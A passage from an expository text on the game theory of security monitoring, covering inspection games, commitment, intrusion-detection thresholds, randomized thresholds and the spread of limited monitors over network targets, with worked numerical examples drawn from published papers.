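Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's other objection was that the police can move first, by announcing a policy and sticking to it. Tsebelis had considered this and thought it made no difference, because if the police enforced more than the equilibrium rate, people would stop breaking the law and the police would then want to enforce less. They would want to, but a commitment is useful because it stops them from doing so, as Maschler showed in the 1960s with his model of an inspector.

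In the base case, a defender who announces a rate slightly above two-thirds faces no attacks and loses about 10 × 2/3 = 6.67 a day on monitoring. A defender who announces a rate slightly below two-thirds is attacked every day and catches almost two-thirds of the attacks. The table gives the defender's daily cost for three sets of payoffs, all with F = 10.

| Defender's payoffs | Equilibrium | Announce just above 2/3 (no attacks) | Announce just below 2/3 (attacks every day) |
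|---|---|---|---|
| G = 5, M = 15 | 5 | 6.67 | 1.67 |
| G = −5, M = 15 | 7.5 | 6.67 | 8.33 |
| G = −5, M = 25 | 8.33 | 6.67 | 11.67 |

With the base payoffs in the top row, the defender does best by announcing a monitoring rate that invites attacks. This reduces its loss from 5 to about 1.67, because it gains 5 from every attack it catches and never wastes a day's monitoring. No owner of a company network would want to invite attacks, so the payoffs must be wrong. If the defender instead loses 5 when it catches an attack, its best policy is to announce a rate that deters attacks. Its loss is then 6.67, compared with 7.5 in equilibrium.

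The defenders in the top and bottom rows come from the simplest game, where they monitor equally often in equilibrium even though one loses an extra 10 for every attack. That loss matters when a defender's announced policy determines the attack rate, and the two defenders should then announce opposite policies. Counting a caught attack as a gain can therefore leave the equilibrium monitoring rate unchanged and still give very bad advice to a defender who can commit to a policy.

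With M = 15, the defender switches between the two policies at G = −2.5. Raising the defender's reward for a catch past that point increases attacks from none to one every day. Andreozzi (2004) named this kind of effect in *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime*. Tsebelis advised raising the reward, which does reduce attacks without commitment.

The problem goes away if a day of close monitoring is counted as costing F whether or not an attack comes. A caught attack then costs the defender at least F, so G is at most −F. If G is exactly −F, the equilibrium attack rate is F/M and the defender's average cost is F, the same as monitoring every day. Announcing a monitoring rate just above B/(B+L) costs only that fraction of F, so the defender always does better by committing.

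Penalties also become useful again. In the middle row, raising L from 5 to 10 lowers the rate the defender has to announce from 2/3 to 1/2 and its cost from 6.67 to 5, while in equilibrium the same change saves the defender nothing.

In the continuous game, commitment matters much less. The defender announces a monitoring level y, knowing that the attacker will respond with effort x = 1 − y/2. The best announcement is y = 1.33, compared with 1.2 without commitment, which lowers attack effort from 0.40 to 0.33 and the defender's cost from −0.64 to −0.67. Attack effort falls gradually as monitoring increases, so there is no threshold at which slightly more monitoring causes a sudden drop in attacks.

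Whether a defender can commit is partly a practical matter. A program that draws the monitoring days at random will keep to its rate after months without an attack, when a manager might be tempted to cut it. Attackers also have to know the rate. Even an attacker who could see whether monitoring was on each day for 100 days could estimate a rate of two-thirds only to within about nine percentage points, so a defender would want to announce a higher rate. But in the middle row, announcing 75% costs 7.5 a day, which uses up the whole saving, and it would still fail to deter an attacker whose L was below 3.3 instead of 5.

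## Can a detector encourage attacks, and how should its threshold be set?

A detector that misses too many attacks can make attacks more frequent than they would be with no detector at all. In the game with alarms, this happens when the detection rate d is below B/(B+L), the chance of being caught at which an attack breaks even. Attacking then stays profitable even if the defender responds to every alarm. Above that rate, a better detector makes attacks rarer.

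### What happens on quiet days

Take the base-case payoffs (F = 10, M = 15, G = 5, B = 10, L = 5) and a detector with d = 0.5 and f = 0.1. An attack breaks even when the defender catches two-thirds of attacks, but responding to every alarm catches only half. The defender therefore has to check some quiet days as well, meaning days without an alarm. If it checks a share s of them, it catches d + (1 − d)s of all attacks. Setting this equal to B/(B+L) gives

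$$s = \frac{B/(B+L) - d}{1-d}$$

which is 1/3 here.

The defender is willing to check some quiet days and leave others alone only if both give the same average payoff. As with alarms, that requires the odds of an attack on such a day to be F/(G+M). By Bayes' rule, the absence of an alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by (1 − d)/(1 − f), so

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{F}{G+M}\cdot\frac{1-f}{1-d}$$

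The last fraction is greater than 1 for any detector that raises more alarms during attacks than at other times, so attacks are more frequent than they would be without a detector. In this example the odds are 1/2 × 0.9/0.5 = 0.9, so p is about 0.47, compared with 1/3 without a detector. A detector with d = 0.8 and f = 0.2 is above the break-even rate and lowers p to about 0.11.

Over 190 days with the weaker detector, there are 90 attacks. The detector raises 45 true alarms and 10 false ones, and the defender responds to all of them. The other 135 days have no alarm, but 45 of them have an attack. The defender checks 45 of those 135 days, catching 15 more attacks and finding nothing on the other 30. In total, the defender catches 60 of the 90 attacks, which is the two-thirds needed to keep attackers at break-even.

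Attacks become more common because the alarms make quiet days, those without an alarm, look safe. If attacks still came one day in three, a quiet day would have only a 22% chance of an attack, too low to justify checking. The defender would then check only after an alarm, and attacking would be worthwhile. Attacks therefore increase until quiet days are worth checking again.

Improving a weak detector makes attacks even more likely. If its false-alarm rate falls from 0.1 to zero, the attack probability rises from 47% to 50%. If its detection rate rises to 0.65 instead, the attack probability reaches 56%. At a detection rate of 0.67, just past the break-even rate, the attack probability falls to 7%.

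### When extra attacks cost the defender anything

More attacks don't always mean higher losses. In this equilibrium, checking every day is one of the plans that the defender is willing to follow, so its average cost is what it would lose by doing that:

$$(1-p)F - pG = F - p(F+G)$$

The same formula holds without a detector, so increasing p raises the defender's cost only if F + G is negative, that is, if a caught attack costs the defender more than a false alarm.

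The table compares three defenders. G + M is 20 for all of them, so they face the same attack rates.

| Detector | Attack probability | Cost if G = 5, M = 15 | Cost if G = −10, M = 30 | Cost if G = −15, M = 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 5.0 | 10.0 | 11.7 |
| d = 0.5, f = 0.1 | 47% | 2.9 | 10.0 | 12.4 |
| d = 0.8, f = 0.2 | 11% | 1.7 | 3.3 | 3.9 |

The weak detector helps the defender with G = 5, because that defender gains from every attack it catches. It makes no difference to a defender that loses as much from a caught attack as from a false alarm, and it hurts one that loses more from a caught attack. The last case is probably the most common, because a caught attack requires repairs as well as an investigation.

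### Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan on the value of an IDS

In 2002, Cavusoglu and colleagues found conditions under which an IDS increases both hacking and the firm's losses. Their 2005 paper, *The Value of Intrusion Detection Systems in Information Technology Security Architecture*, found that a firm gains from an IDS only if the detection rate is above a critical value, which depends on the hacker's benefit and cost. The IDS deters hackers above that value but sustains hacking below it.

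*Assessing the Value of Network Security Technologies* (Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu, 2007) sets out a closely related model. A user who hacks the system gains µ but pays a penalty β if caught. Investigating a user costs the firm c. An investigation always finds any intrusion but may recover only part of the damage.

This is the game with alarms in different notation. The benefit B is µ, the loss L is β − µ, and the critical detection rate B/(B+L) is µ/β. A false alarm costs c, while a caught intrusion costs c plus the damage that the firm can't recover. A caught intrusion therefore costs at least as much as a false alarm, so the rule has no exception for firms that benefit from extra attacks. The firm also loses the business that a hacker would have brought as an ordinary user, which widens the difference between the two costs.

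Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu split the value of an IDS into two parts. The detection effect is what the firm would save by aiming its investigations better if hacking stayed the same, and it is always positive. The deterrence effect is what the firm saves or loses when hackers respond to the IDS. For the defender in the last column of the table, the weak detector saves 1.8 a day through the detection effect, but the extra attacks cost 2.5.

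The result depends on the defender being unable to commit. If this defender could announce that it will respond to every alarm and check slightly more than a third of days without an alarm, and be believed, attacks would stop. It would then check needlessly on 40% of days, at a cost of 4 a day. Deterring attacks by announcement without a detector costs 6.67 a day. A defender who can commit benefits from any detector that is better than chance, because alarms let it check more often when there is an attack than when there isn't.

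### Moving along the operating curve

Most detectors score each event by how suspicious it looks and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold, so d and f depend on where the threshold is set. Lowering it catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. The curve that plots d against f for every possible threshold is the detector's operating curve, or ROC curve.

Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu derive the relation between a detector's false-alarm rate f and detection rate d by assuming that scores follow exponential distributions, in which higher scores are rarer. If harmless events score 1 on average and attacks score 4, a threshold of t gives f = e^(−t) and d = e^(−t/4), so d is the fourth root of f. If the detector separated the two kinds of event better, d would be a higher root of f.

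The next table shows different thresholds along this curve for the defender with G = −15 and M = 35. The break-even detection rate is still two-thirds.

| Threshold | d | f | Attack probability | Cost in equilibrium | Cost if the defender commits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | – | – | 33% | 11.7 | 6.7 |
| 2.77 | 50% | 6% | 48% | 12.4 | 3.8 |
| 1.72 | 65% | 18% | 54% | 12.7 | 2.2 |
| 1.60 | 67% | 20% | 13% | 4.6 | 2.0 |
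| 0.89 | 80% | 41% | 20% | 7.1 | 3.4 |
| 0.42 | 90% | 66% | 27% | 9.3 | 4.9 |

Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu prove that, in their model, the best setting puts the detection rate exactly at µ/β. A higher rate only adds false alarms, because the defender already catches enough attacks to deter them. But the worst setting is right next to the best one. Without commitment, the defender loses 12.7 at a detection rate of 65% and 4.6 at 67%.

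The exact optimum is therefore risky for a real defender, who can only guess at B and L. If L is 4 instead of 5, the break-even rate is 71%, and a detector set at 67% encourages attacks. A detection rate of 80% avoids this for any L above 2.5. If the original guess was right, the higher rate raises the defender's cost from 4.6 to 7.1, which seems reasonable for avoiding the mistake. An error in the threshold matters less to a defender who can commit, because its cost changes smoothly on both sides of the optimum.

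No threshold works well against some attackers. If L is 0.5, the detection rate has to reach 95%, and on this curve that means 82% of harmless events raise an alarm. The attack probability then falls only from 33% to 30%. Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu warn that an IDS may be worth less than their model suggests if penalties are hard to enforce.

Their example shows how narrow the gains can be. An investigation costs 2, an undetected intrusion by an employee costs 150 (100 in damage and 50 in lost business), and the firm recovers half the damage from any intrusion it finds. Hackers gain 8 and pay a penalty of 10 if caught, so the critical detection rate is 80%. At that rate the detector also flags 64% of honest users. Compared with having no detector, the share of users who hack falls from 4% to 3.2%, and the firm's loss per user falls from 6 to 4.8. If the firm set the detection rate at 70%, 6.6%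 of users would hack and the loss would be 8.6.

Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu also consider a firewall, which blocks outsiders before they reach the system. In their model it punishes nobody, so it doesn't deter hacking. The best IDS setting is the same with or without a firewall, but the firewall should be more lenient with an IDS behind it. In the same example, it should stop 55% of illegitimate outsiders when used alone and 49% with an IDS. If the settings are badly chosen, adding a firewall to an IDS can be worse than using the IDS alone, even when each is worth having by itself. The IDS already deters some hacking, so letting all outsiders in can be better than using a firewall that also turns away legitimate ones.

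A threshold chosen for a fixed attack rate can leave the detection rate below the critical value. Ulvila and Gaffney (2004), in *A decision analysis method for evaluating computer intrusion detection systems*, choose the operating point from the curve, the costs and a prior probability of intrusion. With the payoffs in the table and a prior of 1/3, the point with the lowest expected cost is d = 63% and f = 16%. Because d is below the critical value of two-thirds, the attack rate rises to 53%. If the defender recalculates with the new rate, it moves to d = 83% and attacks fall to 22%. The next calculation moves it back to d = 52%, and it keeps going back and forth, as in the example of the firm with the logs.

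### Attackers who can aim below the threshold

In the models so far, the attacker chooses whether to attack but has no control over the score. Many attackers can lower their score by sending fewer packets or copying fewer files. Lisý, Kessl and Pevný (2014), in *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification*, point out that a rational attacker can stay just below a fixed threshold and never set off an alarm. They propose choosing the operating point at random.

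The game of spy and spammer by Dritsoula and colleagues shows why this works. The spy gains c_a for each attack on the file server, and the defender loses the same amount. If the number of attacks reaches the threshold, the spy loses c_d and the defender gains c_d. The defender loses c_fa if it labels a spammer as a spy.

One more attack earns the spy c_a but gets it caught at one more possible threshold. The spy is indifferent if the defender chooses that threshold with probability c_a/c_d. This probability is the same for every threshold, so the defender spreads its choices evenly.

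The spy's strategy follows from the defender's indifference. Raising the threshold from T to T + 1 avoids false alarms on spammers who attack exactly T times, but misses spies who do the same. If a share π of intruders are spies, these two effects balance when

$$P(\text{spy attacks } T \text{ times}) = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{c_{fa}}{c_d}\cdot P(\text{spammer attacks } T \text{ times})$$

In one example, the defender watches for seven periods, one intruder in five is a spy, and c_a = 1, c_d = 15 and c_fa = 23. A spammer attacks the file server in each period with probability 0.1.

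| Attacks on the file server | Spammers | Spies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48% | 0% |
| 1 | 37% | 8% |
| 2 | 12% | 76% |
| 3 | 2% | 14% |
| 4 or more | 0.3% | 2% |

The defender chooses each threshold from 2 to 7 with probability 1/15, and the other 60% of the time it labels nobody a spy. The spy almost never attacks six or seven times, but the defender still needs those thresholds. If the defender never used 7, the spy would be no more likely to get caught with seven attacks than with six, and would prefer seven.

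Randomising the threshold cuts the defender's loss by about a third here. The best fixed threshold is 4, and a spy who knows it attacks three times and never gets caught. The defender then loses 3.25 per spy, including false alarms on spammers, compared with 2.09 under the random threshold. Even an irrational spy who departs from equilibrium can't make the defender worse off, because the game has the same best responses as a zero-sum game.

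### Thresholds on what the attacker gains

In the spy game, the defender can use only a threshold on one count. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2017) removes this restriction. In its model, an attack can have any number of features, such as which machines it touches and in what order, and the defender can use any rule that classifies activity as attack or normal.

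They prove that the defender loses nothing by estimating the reward an attacker would get from the observed activity and raising an alarm if that reward is above a randomly chosen threshold. The defender's choice of detector affects the payoffs only through the probability of detecting each activity. In equilibrium that probability never falls as the reward rises, at least for activities that normal users sometimes engage in, and a random mixture of reward thresholds can produce any set of probabilities with this property.

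Considering only thresholds greatly reduces the number of rules. With 20 possible activities, there are about a million ways to choose which ones to flag but only 21 thresholds. The probability that the defender uses each threshold is mostly the step up in the attacker's reward divided by the attacker's loss if detected. Suppose three attacks are worth 1, 2 and 6 to the attacker, who loses 10 if detected. A defender who randomises over this whole range uses the threshold at 6 with probability 0.4, because the last and largest step, from 2 to 6, is 4, and 4 divided by 10 is 0.4.

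Under the 2017 result, a detector should raise few alarms for activity that is rare but worthless to an attacker, and may raise many for activity that is common but very profitable. Anomaly detectors, by contrast, usually flag whatever is unusual.

The result assumes that the attacker keeps its reward even when the defender detects the attack. Dritsoula and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out spam filtering, since a blocked email earns the spammer nothing. The assumption fits malicious apps better, because they may have collected money or data before the app store removes them. The theorem also assumes that detection costs the attacker the same amount for every attack, so it would not cover a fine based on the amount stolen.

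### Redrawing the threshold

In *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks*, Umsonst, Sarıtaş and colleagues (2024) assume the opposite, that a detected attacker gains nothing. In their model, an attacker falsifies sensor readings in an industrial plant. The defender draws a new detection threshold at random at the start of each period, and the attacker knows the possible thresholds and their probabilities but not the current one.

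With a strict and a loose threshold, the attacker can choose a small attack that neither would detect or a large one that only the strict threshold would detect. Suppose the defender loses 4 per period to false alarms with the strict threshold and 1 with the loose one, and the small attack does damage of 2 and the large one 10.

| Defender's policy | Attacker's choice | Cost of false alarms | Damage | Total |
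|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always strict | small attack | 4.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Always loose | large attack | 1.0 | 10.0 | 11.0 |
| Loose one period in five | either | 3.4 | 2.0 | 5.4 |

If the defender uses the loose threshold one period in five, the large attack does 0.2 × 10 = 2 in damage on average, no more than the small one, so the defender saves 0.6 on false alarms without suffering more damage. Using the loose threshold more often would make the large attack more attractive.

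Umsonst and colleagues show that a fixed threshold is sometimes better than a randomised one. If an attacker is present in only one period in four, the expected damage from a large attack is 2.5. This is less than the 3 that the loose threshold saves on false alarms, so the defender should always use the loose threshold. The paper's model covers this case by giving some probability to an attacker who does nothing.

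Their random threshold also relies on the attacker finishing within one period and being unable to find out the current threshold. They argue that frequent threshold changes are costly in large plants, so the periods can't be very short. An attacker who could safely test the threshold would in effect face a fixed one until the next draw.

### When a fixed threshold is better

Randomising the threshold helps because it stops an attacker from keeping its score just below a known value. If the attacker can't control the score, randomising only makes the detector worse. On the curve with d equal to the fourth root of f, suppose the defender uses the threshold with d = 50% half the time and the one with d = 90% the other half. On average it detects 70% of attacks and raises alarms on 36% of harmless events. A single threshold with the same detection rate raises alarms on only 24%, because the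 curve bends downward and an average of two points on it always lies below it.

*Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* (Vorobeychik and Li, 2014) examines the general question of when a defender should use one classifier and when it should pick between two at random. In the games above, a random threshold is better when three conditions hold: the attacker can adjust the attack to the threshold, attacks are common enough to matter, and false alarms do enough harm that the defender can't just use the strictest threshold. The first condition probably holds for an attacker flooding a server, who can control how much traffic to send, but probably not for one who runs somebody else's program and doesn't know how a detector will score it.

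### Several detectors with fixed thresholds

A defender with several detectors can gain a lot by giving them different thresholds, even without randomising. *Optimal Thresholds for Intrusion Detection Systems* (Laszka, Abbas and colleagues, 2016) models a defender who sets one threshold for each of several computer systems. The attacker knows the thresholds and chooses which systems to attack, and an alarm from any system ends the attack. The attacker can't adjust its score, so the thresholds are fixed. It also loses nothing when caught, so the thresholds limit the damage but don't deter attacks.

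Their smallest example has three systems, a, b and c. Attacking a alone does damage of 3, b alone 5 and c alone 6, while attacking two or more does 7. Suppose every detector misses 10% of attacks. The attacker chooses c, for an expected damage of 0.6, since attacking two systems would do only 0.07. The thresholds on a and b are therefore stricter than they need to be. The detector on a could miss 20% of attacks and the one on b 12% without either system becoming a better target than c, and both detectors would raise fewer false alarms.

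Laszka and colleagues prove more generally that, at the best thresholds, every system is part of at least one of the attacker's best attacks. Otherwise, the defender could relax that system's threshold at no loss. They tested the idea with a simple detector that flags programs making unusual sequences of requests to the operating system, using recordings of normal activity and real attack methods. In the three-system example, the defender's loss was at least 8% higher with the best single threshold shared by all systems than with the thresholds their search method found. In a model of a water network with 18 pressure sensors, it was at least 18% higher.

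The water network result is less certain, because finding the attacker's best combination of systems is computationally hard. Laszka and colleagues had the attacker repeatedly add the most profitable remaining sensor. On networks of up to ten sensors with random thresholds, this found the best attack in about 95% of cases or more, but in the worst case it achieved only 75% of the best payoff. An attacker who finds a better combination might therefore do more damage than the chosen thresholds allow for.

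## How should limited monitoring be spread over many targets?

A defender with many targets and too few monitors has to choose which ones to leave unwatched. In single-target games, an attacker who faces close monitoring can only stay away. With several targets, the attacker can attack another one instead, so watching one target more closely makes the others more attractive.

### Two budgets and a price on every target

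Chen and Leneutre (2009), in *A Game Theoretical Framework on Intrusion Detection in Heterogeneous Networks*, gave each target its own value $W_i$, which is the loss if an attack on it succeeds. The attacker gains $W_i$ from an undetected attack and loses $W_i$ from a detected one, and the defender's gains and losses are the reverse. Attacking, monitoring and false alarms also cost fixed fractions of the target's value, written here as $c_a$, $c_m$ and $c_f$. With detection rate d and false-alarm rate f, the payoffs on one target, as multiples of $W_i$, are

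| | Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | defender $2d-1-c_m$, attacker $1-2d-c_a$ | defender $-(f c_f+c_m)$, attacker 0 |
| Don't monitor | defender $-1$, attacker $1-c_a$ | defender 0, attacker 0 |

The attacker chooses a probability $p_i$ of attacking each target, and these can add up to at most P. The defender chooses monitoring probabilities $q_i$ that add up to at most Q. With one attacker and one defender, neither budget exceeds 1. The total payoffs are

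$$U_A = \sum_i p_i W_i\,(1-c_a-2d\,q_i)$$

$$U_D = \sum_i q_i W_i\,[\,p_i(2d+f c_f)-(f c_f+c_m)\,]-\sum_i p_i W_i$$

Suppose both budgets are fully used. The attacker spreads attacks over several targets only if they all give the same gain v per attack. Setting $W_i(1-c_a-2d\,q_i)=v$ for each of the n watched targets, and making the monitoring probabilities add up to Q, gives

$$v=\frac{n(1-c_a)-2dQ}{\sum_i 1/W_i}, \qquad q_i=\frac{1}{2d}\left(1-c_a-\frac{v}{W_i}\right)$$

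Any target with $W_i(1-c_a)$ below $v$ is a worse choice for the attacker even when nobody monitors it. Chen and Leneutre call the targets above $v$ the sensible target set and describe the rest as "self-secured". One can find the sensible target set by adding targets in decreasing order of value until the next target's $W_i(1-c_a)$ is below $v$.

The attack probabilities come from the defender's side in the same way. The benefit of monitoring has to be the same amount μ on every watched target, so

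$$p_i=\frac{f c_f+c_m+\mu/W_i}{2d+f c_f}$$

with μ set so that the probabilities add up to P. When μ is positive, the attacker hits the less valuable targets in the set more often.

### Three targets and one monitor

Suppose a firm has a customer database worth 30, a mail server worth 15 and a print server worth 5. Let d = 0.6, f = 0.1, $c_a$ = 0.1, $c_m$ = 0.05 and $c_f$ = 0.5, with one monitor (Q = 1) and one attack a day (P = 1).

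With only the database in the set, v is negative, so the set must include the mail server too. With both, v = (1.8 − 1.2)/(1/30 + 1/15) = 6. The attacker can get at most 4.5 from the print server, which is less than 6, so the firm leaves it unwatched. The monitor covers the database 58% of the time and the mail server 42%. The attacker picks the database 36% of the time and the mail server 64%.

The next table compares this with three simpler policies, assuming that the attacker knows the policy and picks the best target.

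| Share of monitoring (database, mail, print) | Attacker's choice | Attacker's gain | Defender's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0%, 0% | mail server | 13.5 | 18.0 |
| 33%, 33%, 33% | database | 15.0 | 19.2 |
| 60%, 30%, 10% (in proportion to value) | mail server | 8.1 | 11.7 |
| 58%, 42%, 0% (equilibrium) | database or mail server | 6.0 | 9.9 |

Dividing the monitor's time in proportion to value gives the mail server too little monitoring and spends a tenth of the time on a machine that nobody would attack. Chen and Leneutre ran a similar comparison with ten targets and 300 random monitoring policies, and the equilibrium policy gave the defender the best result.

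They also argue that any departure from the equilibrium policy leaves the defender worse off if the attacker responds well. This isn't quite true when monitoring has a cost. If the firm moves to 59% and 41%, the attacker strictly prefers the mail server, and the firm's cost falls from 9.9 to 9.7. This small saving is another example of a defender gaining from commitment.

Leaving a target unwatched is safe only if the defender has valued it correctly. Chen and Leneutre assume that the targets' values are independent, which they think fits wireless networks without a hierarchy, where each machine runs on its own. In an office network, an attacker who controls the print server may be able to reach the database from there. If so, the print server would be worth nearly 30 to the attacker, who would attack it every day. The firm would lose about 32 a day, more than three times what it had planned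 for.

### Adding monitors

The table shows what happens as the firm adds monitors while the attacker can still make one attack a day.

| Monitors | Monitoring (database, mail, print) | Attacks (database, mail, print) | Attacker's gain | Defender's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58%, 42%, 0% | 36%, 64%, 0% | 6.0 | 9.9 |
| 2 | 72%, 69%, 58% | 16%, 25%, 59% | 1.0 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 75%, 75%, 75% | 8%, 8%, 8% | 0 | 4.0 |

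With two monitors, the print server receives most of the attacks. A manager who saw this in the logs and moved a monitor there would undo the policy that directs attacks to the least valuable machine.

With three monitors, the firm doesn't use all its capacity. It watches each target 75% of the time, which catches 45% of attacks. This is the break-even rate B/(B+L) from the single-target game, with B = 0.9W and L = 1.1W. Beyond this point, extra monitors or attackers change nothing, and each target is a separate game. Chen and Leneutre give the minimum number of monitors needed to reach this point with N targets as $N(1-c_a)/(2d)$, rounded up. Here the formula gives 2.25, which rounds up to three.

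The attacker's budget can also be too small to justify much monitoring. If the chance of an attack on any given day is only 5%, any attack targets the database, but watching it costs more than it saves, so the firm does best not to monitor at all. At 10%, the attacker has an 8% chance of attacking the database and a 2% chance of attacking the mail server, and the firm watches the database 37.5% of the time and monitors nothing the rest of the time.

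All of these figures depend on the assumption that a caught attacker loses the full value of the target. In a similar payoff table by Liu and colleagues, which Manshaei and colleagues reproduce, a caught attacker loses only the cost of attacking. With that payoff, the break-even detection rate in the example rises from 45% to 90%. If each monitor catches 60% of attacks, the firm can reach 90% only by having several monitors watch the same target.

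Chen and Leneutre also consider assigning two detectors to each target. If each catches 40% of attacks and an alarm from either counts, together they catch 64%, but their false-alarm rate rises from 10% to 19%. In the three-target example, a single 40% detector per target can't deter attacks, so all three targets are attacked every day and the firm loses 12.5. With two detectors per target, each pair runs 70.3% of the time and the loss falls to 7.1. If each detector catches 60% of attacks, adding a second one per target raises the loss from 4.0 to 5.5, because the extra false alarms and monitoring outweigh the better detection.

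The paper's two scenarios, each with ten targets, follow this pattern. In a military network with accurate detectors and low costs, one monitor per target is best. Each monitor works 55.6% of the time, and the network needs at least six. In an airport wireless network, where devices run on batteries and detect less, two monitors per target are best. They work 70.3% of the time, and the network needs at least 15.

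With a single monitor, the sensible set contains six targets in the military network and four in the airport network. When the detector is weaker, the attacker moves less far down the list of targets.

Chen and Leneutre also tested what happens when the defender's estimate of the detection rate is wrong. A 25% error changed the players' payoffs by 5% to 11%, and overestimating the rate did more harm than underestimating it. Errors in the false-alarm rate made almost no difference.

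Chen and Leneutre also study who should move first. In one version of their game, each side chooses, without knowing the other's choice, whether to play the leader's strategy or the follower's. In the only equilibrium, the attacker leads and the defender follows, so the defender doesn't monitor. But this version gives the attacker only two options, both with few or no attacks. An attacker free to do anything would attack every target once monitoring stopped, and they say that the defender still needs enough monitors in reserve. In the three-target example, the firm loses 3.75 a day if it announces a monitoring rate just above 75%, slightly less than the 4.0 it loses in equilibrium.

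### Spreading amounts of effort

In *Multi-dimensional Network Security Game*, players divide effort among targets, whereas Chen and Leneutre's players divide probabilities. Each player has a limited budget, and effort has diminishing returns. The attacker gains and the defender loses a target's value times the probability of a breach, and both lose some payoff for the effort they use. The probability of a breach can be calculated from attack and defence effort in two ways. In the product form, it is the attack's chance of success if undefended times the share of attacks that get past the defence. In the proportion form, it is the attack's strength divided by the combined strength of attack and defence.

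Both forms have exactly one equilibrium, provided that returns diminish strictly in the product form. The proof uses Rosen's theorem, as for the 2004 game. The theorem still applies with budgets because each budget limits only one player's choices.

As an example of the product form, suppose the three targets have the same values as before. An undefended attack succeeds with probability $1-e^{-x}$, a share $e^{-y}$ of attacks gets past the defence, and each unit of effort reduces the payoff of the player making it by 2.

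| | Database | Mail server | Print server |
|---|---|---|---|
| No budget limits: defence | 2.01 | 1.32 | 0.22 |
| No budget limits: attack | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Defence budget of 2: defence | 1.35 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Defence budget of 2: attack | 1.36 | 1.36 | 0.92 |

Without a budget limit, the defender spends on each target until the expected loss there falls to 2, so all three are equally attractive to the attacker. Neither player would attack or defend a target worth less than 2. The attacker would attack one worth between 2 and 4, but defending it would cost the defender more than it saved. A tight budget has the same effect as a higher price for defence. With only 2 units to spend, the defender leaves any target worth less than about 7.8 undefended, including the print server.

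In the product form, both players concentrate on the most valuable targets, and the attacker attacks at least as many targets as the defender defends. Whether the attacker spends more on the valuable targets depends on how defence works. If each unit of defence removes the same fraction of the remaining risk, as in the example, the attacker spends equally on every defended target. If each extra unit removes a smaller fraction, the attacker spends most on the valuable targets. If it removes a larger fraction, the attacker spends less on them.

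In the proportion form, both players spend something on every target. An undefended target would fall to the slightest attack, so the first bit of effort on it is always worthwhile. This seems to fit a contest of strength, such as a flood of traffic against a server's capacity, better than it fits detection, because a feeble attack on an unwatched computer can still fail.

More resources can also hurt the attacker. In the example without a defence limit, an attacker limited to 1.8 units uses 0.6 on each target and has a profit of 2.4. An attacker with 2.1 units or more uses 0.69 on each target, and its profit is only 1.8. The defender responds to the larger attack with more defence, so the attacker uses more resources and gains nothing from them.

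The linear version, in which players again choose probabilities, is close to Chen and Leneutre's game but has the same costs for every target. If monitoring always stops an attack, and attacking and monitoring each cost 2, a defender with enough monitors for all three targets watches the database 93% of the time, the mail server 87% and the print server 60%. Chen and Leneutre's defender watches all three equally. So when there are enough monitors for every target, whether valuable machines deserve more monitoring depends on whether the costs of attacking and monitoring rise in proportion to value. Attack costs often don't, since a password-guessing script costs the same to run against any server. Because the linear version lacks strictly diminishing returns, it can also have several equilibria at certain budget levels.

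### One sensor that sees several components

A network sensor often monitors everything that passes through its location, so one sensor can cover several targets, unlike a monitor assigned to a single target. *Network Inspection for Detecting Strategic Attacks* (Dahan, Sela and Amin, 2017) models a defender who moves a limited number of detectors among locations in a pipeline network. Each detector detects every attack on a certain set of components. All components are equally important, and the attacker can attack several at once.

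Listing every possible placement quickly becomes impractical. With 200 locations, 200 components, ten detectors and ten attacks, the exact calculation has more than 10¹⁶ variables. Dahan and colleagues avoid this calculation by using two numbers. The size of the smallest set cover, n*, is the fewest locations from which detectors could see every component. The size of the largest set packing, m*, is the most components that can be chosen so that no single detector sees two of them.

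Suppose the defender has b detectors, fewer than n*, and rotates them evenly over the locations in the smallest cover. Each location then has a detector a share b/n* of the time, so any attack has at least that chance of detection. The attacker can respond by choosing targets at random from the largest packing. The detectors see at most b of its m* components, so the detection rate is at most b/m*. In equilibrium it therefore satisfies

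$$\frac{b}{n^*}\le \text{detection rate}\le \frac{b}{m^*}$$

as long as the attacker makes fewer than m* attacks, with an upper limit of 1 if b exceeds m*.

In a ring of five linked servers, a sensor on a link sees the two servers at its ends. Three sensors are needed to see all five servers, and at most two servers can be chosen without a link between them. One sensor's detection rate is therefore between 1/3 and 1/2. The exact rate is 2/5, which the defender achieves by placing the sensor on one of the five links at random.

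In a small pipeline network with 23 locations and 34 pipes, n* is 4 and m* is 3. A defender who wants to detect 75% of attacks needs three detectors, since two would catch at most two-thirds. In six of 13 water networks, n* and m* were equal, so the simple rotation was optimal. In the other seven, its detection rate was below the equilibrium rate by at most 1.7% to 6.7%, depending on the network.

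The number of detectors needed depends more on a network's layout than on its size. The network with the most pipes, 25,484, needs 39 detectors for a 75% detection rate, while another with 14,822 pipes, spread over almost four times the length, needs 271.

Dahan and colleagues also prove that the equilibrium detection rate is the same for any number of attacks below m*, so the defender can plan for a single attack. Because all components in their game are equally valuable, each has some chance of being watched, unlike the print server in Chen and Leneutre's game.

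This simple game leaves out deterrence. An attacker loses nothing when caught, so attacks continue even at a detection rate of 75%, and a quarter of them go undetected. With Chen and Leneutre's payoffs, an attacker facing that rate would stop.

### Sensors of unequal quality

In *Network Inspection Using Heterogeneous Sensors for Detecting Strategic Attacks*, McCann and Dahan (2023) let sensors differ in accuracy. They give an exact solution to the game for the case where no component is visible from more than one location. A sensor could be security software, and a location could be a computer that monitors its own closed section of a network.

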